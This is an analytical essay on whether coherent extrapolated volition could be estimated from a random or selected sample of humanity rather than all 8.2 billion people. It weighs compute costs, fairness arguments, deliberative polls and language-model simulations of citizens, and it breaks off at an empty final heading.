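# Extrapolating a sample of humanity instead of every living person

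## What would be computed, and what it would cost for everyone

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a proposed goal for a very powerful artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that such a system should act on what humankind would want if people knew more, had thought longer and were more the people they wish to be, and only where those improved wishes agree. A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want under those conditions. The extrapolation base is the set of people whose volitions count. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, includes all currently existing humans in the base, largely for fairness.

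Taken literally, the proposal requires modelling how some 8.2 billion people would reflect. Possible substitutes that would take less computation include a random sample, a set of groups with similar values, or a statistical model that predicts everyone from a weighted few. Very little has been written about using such substitutes for extrapolated wishes. Most of the relevant evidence comes from surveys, social choice theory, citizens' assemblies and language models that imitate respondents, and it mainly concerns opinions people hold now. How much computation a substitute could save, and how much it could worsen the result, depends first on what the full computation would include.

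### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky explains volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. He has decided on box A, but in a plain sense he wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this second sense his volition.

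The boxes are an easy case because learning where the diamond is would hardly change Fred. The case is harder if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and someone wants his view on how to program a benevolent AI. He would need years of education, new skills and answers to moral questions he cannot yet ask. Different possible Freds would finish that education with different answers, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them.

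Extrapolation changes more than Fred's knowledge. In another example, Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. He calls the whole procedure the "dynamic". It starts from a readout of Fred's brain or a rougher model of his mind, adds what Fred does not know, and produces an interpretation of what Fred would want.

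Three quantities describe how well this goes for a given person and question:

- Spread is unpredictability. If Fred might or might not want a banana tomorrow, depending on chance or on facts out of reach, his volition on bananas is a range of possibilities with no single answer in it.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred would refuse the banana if he had it and complain if he did not.
- Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present Fred. At short distance he agrees once he hears the explanation, at medium distance he needs long education and argument, and at long distance he finds it incomprehensible.

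Spread affects how much computation is needed. One run of Fred's future gives only one of the Freds he might become, so to find the range, an AI has to run his future several times or calculate the range another way. The same is true for every sampled person.

### Agreement among billions

To get from many volitions to one course of action, the AI looks for coherence, which in Yudkowsky's sense is strong agreement among many volitions that are neither muddled nor widely spread, with no strong disagreement against it. Coherence rises with the number of people who agree and with how strong and settled their wishes are, so a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. The AI is meant to need less consensus to prevent a narrow set of futures than to bring one about, and distance weakens a "do this" faster than a "don't". Where volitions don't cohere,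 the AI leaves the matter alone. In Arbital's example, it would stop people from being destroyed but would not choose their pizza toppings.

An ordinary opinion poll would therefore collect too little. A sample has to provide a direction, a strength, a degree of muddle and a spread for each person, and it has to include the tenth who feel strongly as well as the majority who feel mildly. The rule for combining these quantities into a decision is also unsettled. Yudkowsky reconsidered his rules on coherence and influence in the same 2004 paper, and kept them only as possible features of the starting procedure. Without a settled rule, nobody can say exactly how much a sampling error would matter.

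Yudkowsky also defines humankind's wish as what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", which complicates any plan to extrapolate them one at a time. He does not want to extrapolate the person someone would become alone in a padded cell, so the model has to include people influencing one another. This is partly for realism and partly because he expects social life to be one of the things that make people kinder. He concedes that social interaction is probably intractable to predict, but thinks it is no worse than a single mind in this respect.

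### How much detail

Answering the first question appended to the paper, about how extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky said he was thinking of a detailed model of each individual mind. The model would approximate what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into your mind, had you sit and think for a year, and then looked at your opinion after fifty years of growing up. He added that most individual detail might not matter to the outcome, because it might only add to the spread or fail to cohere with the rest of humanity.

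In the same answers, he also says that the volition that counts is a population's, and that some features of a population are easier to predict than any member of it. For instance, an approximate extrapolation might support 99% confidence that a perfect one would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition. If all that humanity needs from CEV is "emergency first aid", he thinks even "extremely gross modeling from a tiny information base" might get some aspects right.

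These remarks are the closest the paper comes to an argument for sampling, but they are guesses, and Yudkowsky offers no calculation or experiment to support them. They also depend on using the result for modest purposes. A crude model may be enough to find agreement that people should not starve, but it may omit details that matter to the design of a permanent constitution. Yudkowsky does propose defining the target by a detailed process, which may take too much computation to run, and having the AI estimate that process's outcome by whatever means work.

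### The price of fifty years

Extrapolating every living person would take too much computation to be practical, and a rough calculation shows how much. It needs a figure for running one brain, which Carlsmith (2020) gives in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* The figure is in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. After consulting more than 30 experts and comparing four methods of estimation, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He found a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and thought there was less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. He also warned readers not to rely heavily on these numbers.

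Fifty years is about 1.6 × 10⁹ seconds. Multiplication gives the following totals, which are illustrations, not a forecast of how anyone would build such a system.

| Operations per second for one brain | One person, 50 years | 1,000 people | 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10²² | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10³² |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10³⁴ |
| 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁹ | 1.3 × 10³⁶ |
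| 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10³³ | 1.3 × 10⁴⁰ |

Training runs for large AI models give a sense of scale. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest known training run. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, gives a newer and higher but second-hand figure, a New York Times estimate of nearly 10²⁷ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the middle estimate for a brain, 1,000 people would take about as much computation as three Grok 4 runs, or between one and two runs of Astra's size, and everyone would take as much as some 13 million runs of Astra's size.

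Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest site in December 2025 could complete over 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month. At about 2 × 10²⁵ operations per run, that site would need roughly four months to extrapolate 1,000 people and 2.7 million years to extrapolate all 8.2 billion. Lee expects one Wisconsin site to manage over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the times to eleven days and 240,000 years.

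Growth in hardware helps sampling far more than it helps extrapolating everyone. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026), a forum analysis built on many stated assumptions, projects a training run of 2.2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2031, enough to extrapolate about 140,000 people. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (Epoch AI, 2024) projected that the power plans then under discussion could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, enough for between 6,000 and 190,000 people. An AI able to carry out CEV at all might have far more computing power than these projections assume, which would weaken the case for sampling to save computation. That case is strongest early on, when the first decisions have to be made with limited hardware.

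### How the result moves

If a brain needs 10¹⁷ operations a second, every total grows a hundredfold, and a sample of 1,000 people would take most of the compute in Nesov's 2031 run. At 10¹³, the same sample would take less compute than training GPT-4 did, but all of humanity would still take as much as 130,000 runs of Astra's size. Present machines could not extrapolate all of humanity at any value in Carlsmith's plausible range, and at the top of that range they could not extrapolate even a small sample.

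Shortcuts make a bigger difference to the amount of computation. Yudkowsky never required that the AI run anyone's brain step by step. An AI might predict where fifty years of reflection would lead without simulating them, much as an astronomer predicts an eclipse without waiting for it. A budget of 10²⁷ operations, the size of one large training run, leaves 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for each of 8.2 billion people. That is two minutes of brain activity at the middle estimate. It is also enough for a language model with 1.3 trillion active parameters, the size Nesov assumes for a frontier model of 2026, to produce about 47,000 tokens (word fragments), by the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token. The AI could therefore write as much reasoning about every living person as fills a short novel. This calculation doesn't show whether reasoning of that length could accurately stand in for fifty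 years of growing up.

Modelling interactions would add proportionally far more computation for all of humanity than for a sample. Among 8.2 billion people there are about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs. If each pair spent one extra second together, modelling both brains would take 6.7 × 10³⁴ operations, five times as many as modelling everyone for fifty years. A sample of 1,000 people has only 499,500 pairs, and a full hour for each would add about 0.2% to the sample's total.

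Real lives do not contain all those meetings, since one second with every other person on Earth would take 260 years. People grow up among a few hundred or a few thousand others, and the time they spend together already falls within the fifty years, so realistically the computation needed for interaction grows roughly in proportion to the number of people. Realistic interaction is a problem for the sample but not for the full count, because a thousand people drawn at random from the whole world will almost all be strangers. The AI must either let them grow up with one another, which is a different upbringing from any they would have had, or also model their families, friends and colleagues. If it fully models 200 companions for each person, the thousand become 201,000 and the total computation rises to 3.2 × 10²⁹.

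### What a smaller sample does not save

The total cost has roughly the form F + n × r × c, where n is the number of people modelled, r is the number of runs per person, c is the cost of one run, and F is the sum of all one-time costs. Using a sample reduces n and the work of gathering detailed data on each person, but it doesn't change F.

The largest item in F is finding a valid method of extrapolation. Yudkowsky points out that one could attach the label "volition-extrapolating" to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. A method with a subtler fault, such as treating the prejudices in its training data as wisdom, would produce the same kind of error for every person. This is statistical bias, which does not shrink as the sample grows, so extrapolating everyone would not remove it. Finding a sound method is also as hard for a thousand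 people as for everyone.

Carlsmith's estimate also assumes the right software, which he says may be very hard to create, and it concerns only performance on tasks. A system can solve problems as well as Fred does without having Fred's loyalties or his way of changing his mind. Training a system also usually takes far more computation than using it. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that took about a billion times as many operations to train as it needs to label one picture. He also leaves out memory and data transfer speed, either of which may limit a system before arithmetic does.

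Sampling also does not shorten the time it takes to model one person's life. Each modelled year depends on the year before, so extra machines can model more people in parallel, but they cannot start Fred's fortieth year before his thirty-ninth has finished. To model fifty years in four months, every model has to run about 150 times faster than real time, whether there are ten models or ten billion.

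Extrapolation also raises a moral problem, because a model of a person may be so detailed that it is itself a person, with interests of its own. A smaller sample would create fewer such beings. Yudkowsky worries that forbidding them altogether could bias the extrapolation systematically or keep it from getting started, and modelling fewer people would not change that risk.

### Three ways to include a person

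A plan can "include everyone" in three ways. A person is in the definition if her extrapolated volition is part of what the AI is trying to get right. She is in the data if the AI has information about her in particular. She is in the computation if the AI fully extrapolates her, working through her own reflection in detail.

The definition, the data and the computation can each include different people. If the AI estimates the volition of humankind from a random sample of a thousand, the definition still covers all 8.2 billion people, while the computation includes a thousand. A statistical model that predicts everybody from existing records has nearly everyone in the data and few or none in the computation. The dead can be in the data through the books they left, although CEV's definition doesn't include their wishes. The people who keep a sampled person company through her fifty extrapolated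 years are in the computation even if the AI never consults their wishes. Yudkowsky writes that he would enjoy knowing that his own details and choices had played a part in the extrapolation, but he guesses that CEV could work without this.

A sample of a thousand people can therefore be used in two ways. If the definition still covers all 8.2 billion people, the sample is used to estimate the result for everyone, and that estimate can be wrong. The definition could instead cover only the thousand. Their result would then not be an estimate for anyone else, so it couldn't be wrong in that way, but everyone else's wishes would count only as far as the thousand happened to care about them.

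## The case for including every living person

Yudkowsky's reasons for counting all of humankind are about who has authority over the result. They would apply even if the AI never modelled most people in any detail.

### No extra votes for the builders

Whoever programs the AI will choose whose volitions it consults. Yudkowsky calls programmers "ordinary shmucks" who do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He will hear anyone's advice on what the AI should do, but he deletes the adviser's name before considering it. For example, a man called Dennis may sincerely think it fair for him to own the world. With the names gone, nobody else has a reason to recommend a world with a single owner, since that owner could be Dennis.

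Yudkowsky applies the same test to people whose values he abhors. Suppose al-Qaeda's programmers were about to build such an AI, and were cautious enough to fear they might be wrong. They could ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an. Since they could not persuade him to include only Muslims either, Yudkowsky thinks they would end up telling him to distrust his present self, extrapolate, and include the whole world, advice that Yudkowsky then takes himself.

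This reasoning also counts against a panel of the wisest people. Programmers would need a definition of wisdom to pick the panel, and Yudkowsky regards writing their own definition into the AI as taking over the world by proxy. He also asks why the AI shouldn't extrapolate everyone, if even the best people may not be good enough until it has extrapolated them.

The pseudonymous forum writer Phlebas rejects this in *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* (2011), and would start with a small distinguished group, such as winners of the Nobel Prizes other than the Peace Prize. Phlebas would want al-Qaeda to use all of humanity but feels no obligation to do the same, believing that al-Qaeda would probably choose a group worse than humanity as a whole and that the laureates are better. Phlebas also thinks any unfairness hardly matters beside the joy and suffering at stake. One commenter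 replied that laureates stand out mostly for intelligence, which extrapolation is meant to supply anyway, and that great science is no sign of good character. Every rival project can also make Phlebas's argument for its own favourites, so the argument is most useful to a builder who is sure of finishing first.

Yudkowsky is cautious about how much conflict including every living person would prevent. Doing so offers nothing to someone like Dennis, who simply wants power. Yudkowsky also says he doesn't know whether people running rival projects, if they were careful enough to doubt themselves, would still have something to fight over.

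### Agreeing before anyone knows the answer

Arbital adds an argument about timing, using the example of two honest physicists whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure or be happy with a number in between. But both could accept an AI that works out the mass from evidence by the rules of probability, especially if it has not yet produced an answer.

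People who disagree about morality could do something similar. If Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated volition rather than Bob's, she needs the support of Carol, Dennis and Evelyn. They would support her only if they expected her volition to be closer to theirs than Bob's is, and in that case they may as well ask for their own volitions to count. Arbital therefore treats "everyone alive" as a Schelling point, an option that people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. People could commit to it now, before they know who will build the AI.

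Drawing the boundary at all living people excludes other mammals. Including them would build in a judgment that people might abandon on reflection, and extrapolated animals might have wishes that humans would regret having included. Arbital acknowledges that both reasons would equally support excluding everyone except the AI's builders. It distinguishes the two cases on political grounds, because other mammals don't sponsor the project or get angry if someone tries to take over the world.

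Including only living people also leaves out the dead, who have a better claim to inclusion than animals. Their volitions would be less alien than an animal's, and some of them, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, contributed to the work. The living can still choose to include them, and Arbital notes that dead people such as the physicist Leo Szilard won't be able to complain if they are left out.

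Arbital includes young children and uncontacted tribes, although they, like the dead, cannot complain about being left out. Ignoring powerless people who are alive seems worse than ignoring powerless people who are dead, and the living will have to inhabit the future that the AI shapes. Relatives of those excluded might also take offence, and exceptions would complicate the boundary. The best of these reasons is that the living will inhabit the future, which explains why a child has a claim that a dead person such as Leo Szilard lacks. But this reason applies equally to people not yet born, whom the base leaves out.

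Including a baby leaves open how to extrapolate her. Yudkowsky points out that the idea that infants should become adults comes from genes and parents, not from a six-month-old's own mind. An AI that followed only her own psychology might lead her away from growing up. This is one reason he wants a collective volition, in which other people's wishes for her also count.

### Other places to draw the line

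A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that "everyone alive" is an obvious stopping place. Others could propose equal weight for every creature an AI can plausibly extrapolate, or for every human who has ever lived. They could also give weight to people who would have existed in future generations, or weight the living by their current influence. The commenter thinks none of these choices is natural enough to keep people from arguing for another.

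The commenter's second objection is more damaging. If the purpose is to stop people from fighting over AI, the usual method would be to give each person enough influence to make cooperation worthwhile. Equal weight gives almost every researcher, investor and regulator less than that. Suppose 100,000 people could build, fund or block the system. Together they would hold about 0.001% of the total weight. Abundance might compensate those who only want happy, normal lives, but many people also care how the rest of the world turns out, and those wishes compete for the same resources.

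One reply is that humanity is a natural coalition, because humans have to cooperate with one another over what an AI will care about and don't have to cooperate with dolphins or the dead. Leaving animals out of the base is not a judgment on their moral worth, because people who care about animals bring that concern with them.

Taken strictly, though, the coalition argument favours the powerful. A commenter on *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* argues that any two people would prefer a volition extrapolated from just the two of them to one extrapolated from everybody. The base therefore shrinks to the builder and whoever could have stopped the builder, which leaves out infants and uncontacted tribes. The need for cooperation can explain why the base has to satisfy the powerful, but the case for including everyone else has to rest on fairness and the value of a simple rule.

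Counting each living person once has practical value. Anyone can understand the rule, whereas unequal weights would give everyone a reason to argue for a larger share and leave outsiders to judge a complicated formula. People are most likely to accept the rule early, while nobody knows which project will succeed, and least likely to once a few of them are confident of winning.

Arbital also offers contributors some protection. It considers the possibility that 90% of humanity, even after extrapolation, would endorse a world in which they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. To guard against this, the AI would work out everyone's CEV, then extrapolate the project's contributors, weighted by contribution, and let them only accept or reject the result. If they rejected it, the AI would repeat the calculation without the extrapolated minds that would ignore everyone else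 if they had unchecked power. If they rejected the second result, the AI would shut down. Because contributors would have only a veto, this arrangement may reassure an investor who fears a terrible outcome but not one who wants a particular future.

### Everyone in the definition, fewer in the computation

None of these arguments requires the AI to model everyone in detail. Yudkowsky gave his example of 78% to 82% agreement when asked about models so detailed that they become people. He replied that banning such models might limit how accurately an AI could predict individuals, but that humankind's volition might still be predictable. He suggested that this might be enough even to write a successor to the first process, which would serve until people could vote directly.

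Yudkowsky is willing to accept approximation because he expects CEV to look for an acceptable course of action, not the best one. The AI would choose something satisfactory across the range of what the population might want. He concedes that the result might not be the best decision of any individual, or even the best vote of any real humanity.

In the discussion of Phlebas's post, the commenter wedrifid argues that if computing with a subset is the most practical way to find humanity's CEV, a competent AI can discover that without anyone narrowing the definition. Phlebas answers that the AI still depends on what the programmers told it to look for, and that they could study and test a small group of minds far more closely than seven billion. Closer testing is a good reason to develop the method on a few people, but it doesn't entitle those people to decide for everyone else.

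Yudkowsky's example also requires more than a poll with a small margin of error. It concerns what a perfect extrapolation would show, so the 99% confidence has to cover mistakes in the method as well as chance in who is sampled. Agreement of about 80% would not show whether the proposal is decent or how strongly the other fifth objects, and Yudkowsky's own worst case involves a majority of that size.

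### Starting with a sample and adding everyone later

Phlebas assumes that programmers would need detailed brain scans of everyone before turning on the AI. Seven billion scans might cost too much, and some people would refuse. If the first run shut itself down, the public might not tolerate a second attempt. A small group would avoid many of these problems, and Phlebas notes that the process it starts might eventually grow to include all humans. A commenter suggested choosing the group by lottery, which would solve most of the practical problems without relying on laureates.

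A fair lottery is also consistent with much of Yudkowsky's argument. No programmer gets an extra vote, and every living person has the same expected share before the draw. Yudkowsky joked that he would choose the AI's random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers for a program's chance processes, by rolling thirteen six-sided dice, which have about 13 billion possible results, enough to pick out any one person alive. He sees little point in fighting over a seed because nobody can tell whom it will favour. But people can tell whom a list of a thousand names favours, so they have a motive to interfere with the draw or put pressure on those chosen.

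Extending the process later is harder to guarantee. Yudkowsky writes that a first process "should not start out having already taken one-way steps". He uses this principle to argue against an AI that serves each person's volition separately. A collective process can decide to become an individual one, but he calls this change a one-way hatch because separate individual volitions have no way to rewrite the rules that govern how they interact.

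The same caution favours starting with everyone. All of humanity can decide to delegate to a sample, and the people who give up their influence take part in that decision. A sample that holds the authority can admit the rest of humanity, but only its own members take part in the decision. They may have good reasons to admit everyone else, but the people outside cannot force them to.

In Yudkowsky's worst case, 80% of extrapolated humanity turns out selfish and coherent, and votes to rewrite the process so that it includes only themselves, or to make the other 20% grow up selfish too. He calls this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it. The calculation would at least include the minority's volitions. If a sample of 1,000 voted to include only themselves, they would exclude all but one person in every 8.2 million. Each member would also have more to lose by letting everyone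 in, since her share would fall from a thousandth to one part in 8.2 billion.

In Arbital's contributor check, the AI would ignore any thoughts that extrapolated people have about being checked, so that the check does not change their answers. As a partial remedy, the AI could similarly extrapolate the sampled people as if they didn't know they had been chosen. This would resemble Yudkowsky's rule of deleting the adviser's name, and would remove the most direct temptation. But the sampled people might still favour others who resemble them, and the AI would be withholding a fact from people whose volition is supposed to reflect what they would want if they knew more.

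### What a provisional sample could decide

The danger is much smaller if the sample has no authority of its own and is used only to estimate everyone's volition. Nobody would then have to agree to admit the rest of humanity, because new information about them would improve the estimate. The AI would also have reason to correct a rigged draw, whereas if the definition covered only the thousand people drawn, even a rigged thousand would count as correct. The programmers would still need to set the date on which the base is counted, or people who died before the AI reached them would be left out.

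An estimate can still have permanent effects once the AI acts on it. A provisional decision is reasonably safe if people outside the sample could reverse it later without too much difficulty or harm, and if it doesn't change who counts or how. Temporarily preventing anyone from releasing a lethal virus meets both conditions, since the AI can lift the restriction later. Feeding starving people can't be reversed, but hardly anyone would later want to reverse it, and not feeding them would be just as permanent.

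A sample could also hold a veto, like the contributors in Arbital's plan. This fits Yudkowsky's view that the first process should be cautious about approving actions and sensitive to objections. A mistaken veto usually causes delay, although delay may also lead to deaths. A sample's failure to object is weaker evidence, because the sample may include nobody from a small group that strongly objects.

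Altering people's minds, creating a large population of new voters, or changing the rule for who counts would fail the tests. Writing the permanent successor process would also fail, even though Yudkowsky suggests that an approximate result might be enough for it. He guesses that the successor will contain a bill of rights, which might bind every later system forever. Binding them based on a provisional estimate would be a very large, irreversible step. A sample could help draft such rights, and the AI could wait to adopt them until it had better evidence about everyone or people could vote directly.

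To prevent the sample from changing these limits, the programmers would have to write a rule that the AI's first process could not amend. Yudkowsky distrusts such rules and says that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. The rule would do less harm if it expired once the process included everyone. All of humanity could then rewrite it, but an 80% majority could also vote to exclude the other 20%. Yudkowsky would not write a rule against this into the AI. At most, he would rely on a "Last Judge", a person who previews the outcome and may only approve or stop it.

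## The case for a random sample that deliberates

In 2012 a writer on the forum LessWrong argued that a safe AI would take longer to build than an unsafe one, partly because CEV would need so much computation. The writer suggested extrapolating a random sample of humanity, at least at first, and accepted that this would give a poorer estimate of what humanity wants. The AI could instead pursue some fixed goal while it gathered enough computing power to extrapolate everyone, but then its builders might have to prove that each step of its self-improvement was safe.

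### Brains as evidence

A commenter called Manfred thought the sample would lose less than the writer feared. In his view, an AI running CEV has to work out one abstract procedure, and people's brains are evidence about what that procedure is. If individual readings scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n readings from a random sample has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so quadrupling the sample halves the typical error. Going from 1,000 people to all 8.2 billion would take 8.2 million times the computation and make the error about 2,900 times smaller.

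Another commenter objected that the error might shrink more slowly if the procedure can be arbitrarily complicated. Manfred conceded that he had been speaking loosely. A procedure has no standard deviation, and the search for the best one might never settle, since it may always be possible to please someone by adding a special case. But he still expected features of the output to settle as the AI examined more people. Whatever all humans share would become clear almost at once, and the AI could treat differences between people as small departures from a large common model.

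The argument works best for that common model. Some people may want different things even after full reflection, and a larger sample won't bring them closer to agreement. It will only show more precisely how many are on each side. CEV also requires that count, which a random sample can provide.

### Lot against merit

The square-root rule holds only for people drawn at random. Adding more Nobel laureates to a panel gives a better estimate of what laureates want, which may not be what everyone wants. Phlebas's case for laureates therefore depends on their values being better than average or easier to work with, and *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* argues for both.

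Similar people have fewer conflicting goals, so their volitions should show less muddle and spread, and the AI is more likely to find something they agree on. But CEV relies on disagreement to restrain the AI. A panel with similar training and habits might agree on questions that divide humanity, and the AI would then act where it should have held back.

Phlebas also thinks a distinguished panel is safer because programmers may get the extrapolation slightly wrong, and it is better to start from refined values than to rely on the procedure to refine them. A commenter replied that if the procedure could pick out only the most altruistic wishes of a chosen few, limiting it to those few would hardly make it easier to program, and if it couldn't, the panel's own failings would carry over into the result. The commenter also worried about relying on people with similar backgrounds, brains and ideologies,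 and "unusually large egos".

Phlebas admits that laureates might all come under the influence of one person or ideology, but argues that any group is safer than a single individual, who might be a psychopath. Choosing the group by lottery makes this protection dependable. If one person in a hundred is hostile to everybody else, a random panel of 1,000 will contain about ten such people and almost never a majority. Choosing prizewinners doesn't guarantee this, because whatever led a committee to choose one of them may have led it to choose the rest.

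Fame is also a poor basis for choosing whom to extrapolate. One commenter imagined aliens who make every human name a moral spokesman for the species without consulting anyone else, and who kill those who don't name the winner. Several participants would have named the Pope, mainly because they expected others to. Another commenter pointed out that the builders of an AI don't have to guess whom others would pick. They could use everyone, a random sample, or volunteers they had screened for sociopathy. But screening would again let somebody decide whose character is acceptable.

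Phlebas would consider combining distinguished people with others chosen by lot. Distinguished people could contribute more safely as witnesses, who can persuade the panel but not vote. Deliberative polls already use experts this way.

### A public with time to think

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl imagined a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand citizens, chosen by lot. They would study one issue for about a year, meeting by telecommunications, and then announce their choices. Dahl wanted such bodies to complement legislatures. He thought their verdict could represent what all citizens would decide if they could use the best available knowledge. His proposal is a modest kind of extrapolated volition that needs no theory of the mind, because real people do the thinking.

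James Fishkin, another political scientist, began developing a shorter version, called the deliberative poll, in the late 1980s. Organisers recruit people at random, which keeps activists and people with time to spare from selecting themselves. They usually pay participants and cover their travel so that poorer people can come. Everyone answers a survey before seeing any material. This records their initial opinions, and organisers can also use it to check whether the people who attend differ from those who answered but stayed at home.

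Participants then receive a briefing that people from opposing sides have checked, which limits the organisers' power to steer them. They discuss it in small groups with moderators, who try to keep confident speakers from dominating. Random assignment to the groups prevents like-minded people from gathering in one room. Each group prepares questions for a panel of competing experts, so participants have some control over which gaps in their knowledge the experts fill.

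At the end, the participants answer the original survey again in private. They don't have to reach a consensus, and privacy reduces the pressure to conform. A randomly chosen control group answers both surveys without taking part in the discussions. If its opinions change as much as the participants' do, the cause is probably something in the news.

A weekend deliberative poll covers only part of what extrapolation requires. Arbital lists three directions for extrapolating a person: more knowledge of facts, more arguments considered, and more reflectivity, meaning greater self-knowledge and to some degree greater self-control. The briefing and the experts add knowledge, and the small groups add arguments, but nothing in the programme is designed to help participants notice when, like Fred, they call a man dangerous because they hate him. The poll is therefore better evidence about how to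 choose and inform a panel than about what its members would want after fifty years.

### Leike's simulated mini-publics

Jan Leike's *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023) suggests that language models learn from such panels and then imitate them. Leike led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, but he presented the idea as his own and not as company policy. He published it on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, and described it in the subtitle as building towards CEV with language models.

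Leike proposes simulating deliberation because a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months, while an AI system may face millions of questions about values and need provisional answers within minutes. He estimated that a dollar's worth of the cheap models of 2023 could simulate tens of hours of deliberation. He wants people to remain involved in important decisions and offers the simulation as a cheap approximation of democratic processes, not a substitute for them.

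The plan has four steps:

1. Collect questions on which reasonable people with the same information may disagree, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, and record them. AI assistants gather the facts and set out the competing arguments, so that the people can concentrate on value judgments. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views, because people of the same age, sex and region often disagree.
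3. Train a language model to continue the recorded discussions as each participant would, given that participant's background.
4. For a new question, run several copies of the model with different backgrounds, let them deliberate, and combine their conclusions.

Leike considers three ways to combine the conclusions. The copies could argue until they reach a compromise, although some questions may not have one. They could hold an ordinary vote, which tends to neglect a minority with strong views. Or they could use quadratic voting, which lets voters cast several votes on one issue, with each extra vote costing more than the last. A minority can then concentrate its influence on what it cares about most. Real voters might secretly trade their votes, but the designers of a simulation can prevent that.

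The people who deliberated can evaluate the model by rating how well it represents them. A better test, which Leike considers closest to what matters, compares the model's decisions with those of a real mini-public. It is also the most expensive test, because someone has to hold the real event. He would keep repeating such checks, using real people's backgrounds in the simulation to make the comparison possible. He would also rerun each simulation with other participants to see how much the outcome depends on who takes part.

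The proposal intentionally avoids extrapolation. Leike wants to represent the values people hold now, and if those change, he would record new deliberations and retrain the model, so moral progress would happen at human speed. CEV would need simulated people who develop over time, and Leike doesn't know how to make them wiser without changing their values, since education tends to change the values of real people too. Such changes are possible errors in his proposal, but CEV is meant to capture some of them. An AI extrapolating volitions would therefore need a way to distinguish growth that a person would welcome from distortion.

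### What simulated citizens do in discussion

Tests from 2026 suggest that language models can produce a convincing discussion without reproducing the public's views or its reasons for changing them. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 640 written profiles of Koreans and asked which of two positions each person would choose on eight policy questions. The model's answers differed from those of matching groups in national surveys by an average of 29 percentage points. Of 110 differences between demographic groups, the model got the direction right in 49 and reversed it in 51.

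The simulated citizens were also too alike. When the model answered the original questionnaire, two profiles of the same sex, age, education and region chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real respondents matched in the same way. Adding four demographic facts to the prompt reduced the average error from 41 points to 30, but adding a full life story did not reduce it further. Five other models were similarly inaccurate.

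The researchers put six simulated citizens in each room, three on each side, and had them speak in turn for three rounds. The citizens responded to one another and gave reasons for both sides, and between 35% and 50% of them changed position. The researchers then repeated the discussions but let each citizen see only its own earlier contributions. In five of six models, the rooms finished with almost the same balance of opinion as in the original discussions. Other citizens' arguments had some effect, mostly on the one question that divided the profiles, but much of the change happened without them. A one-line reminder of each citizen's starting position sharply reduced changes of position.

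Readers of the transcripts could easily have missed this, because groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well as the others on justification, respect and responsiveness, and somewhat worse only on concern for the common good.

The last test used a real event, a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated citizens from the survey records of real respondents. The simulated citizens didn't reproduce the panel's initial opinions or the way those opinions changed. The results of these tests show why Leike needs the expensive comparison with real panels. They don't refute his plan, because the models worked from prompts and had not trained on recorded deliberations.

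Another test, *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), used 526 personas and 72 questions from America in One Room, an American deliberative poll, to compare how models and people revise their beliefs after receiving balanced information. None of the models matched the people, and three model families changed their beliefs five to seven times as much as people did. A simulation can therefore react too strongly to a briefing and still give too little weight to what other participants say.

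Language models have done better at talking with citizens than at standing in for them. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 conversations between real people and language models shifted average opinions on 65 policy questions in much the same directions as earlier deliberative polls had, although they also spread people's views further apart. This supports having the AI brief a panel and answer its questions. *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* likewise recommends simulations that support human judgment without replacing it, and *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models cannot perform some of democracy's functions even in principle.

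All these findings concern present opinions and present models, so they apply to extrapolated volitions only by analogy. An AI capable of CEV should imitate people far better, but its predictions would be harder to check, because no real panel has reflected for fifty years and could be compared with them. Even for ordinary assemblies, it is still unclear how deliberation shapes people's views and recommendations, according to *From Dialogue to Decision* (Poole-Dayan, 2025). Before relying on the AI's longer predictions, the builders could at least require it to predict how real panels change over a weekend and how people in old records changed over decades.

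### From the lottery to a decision

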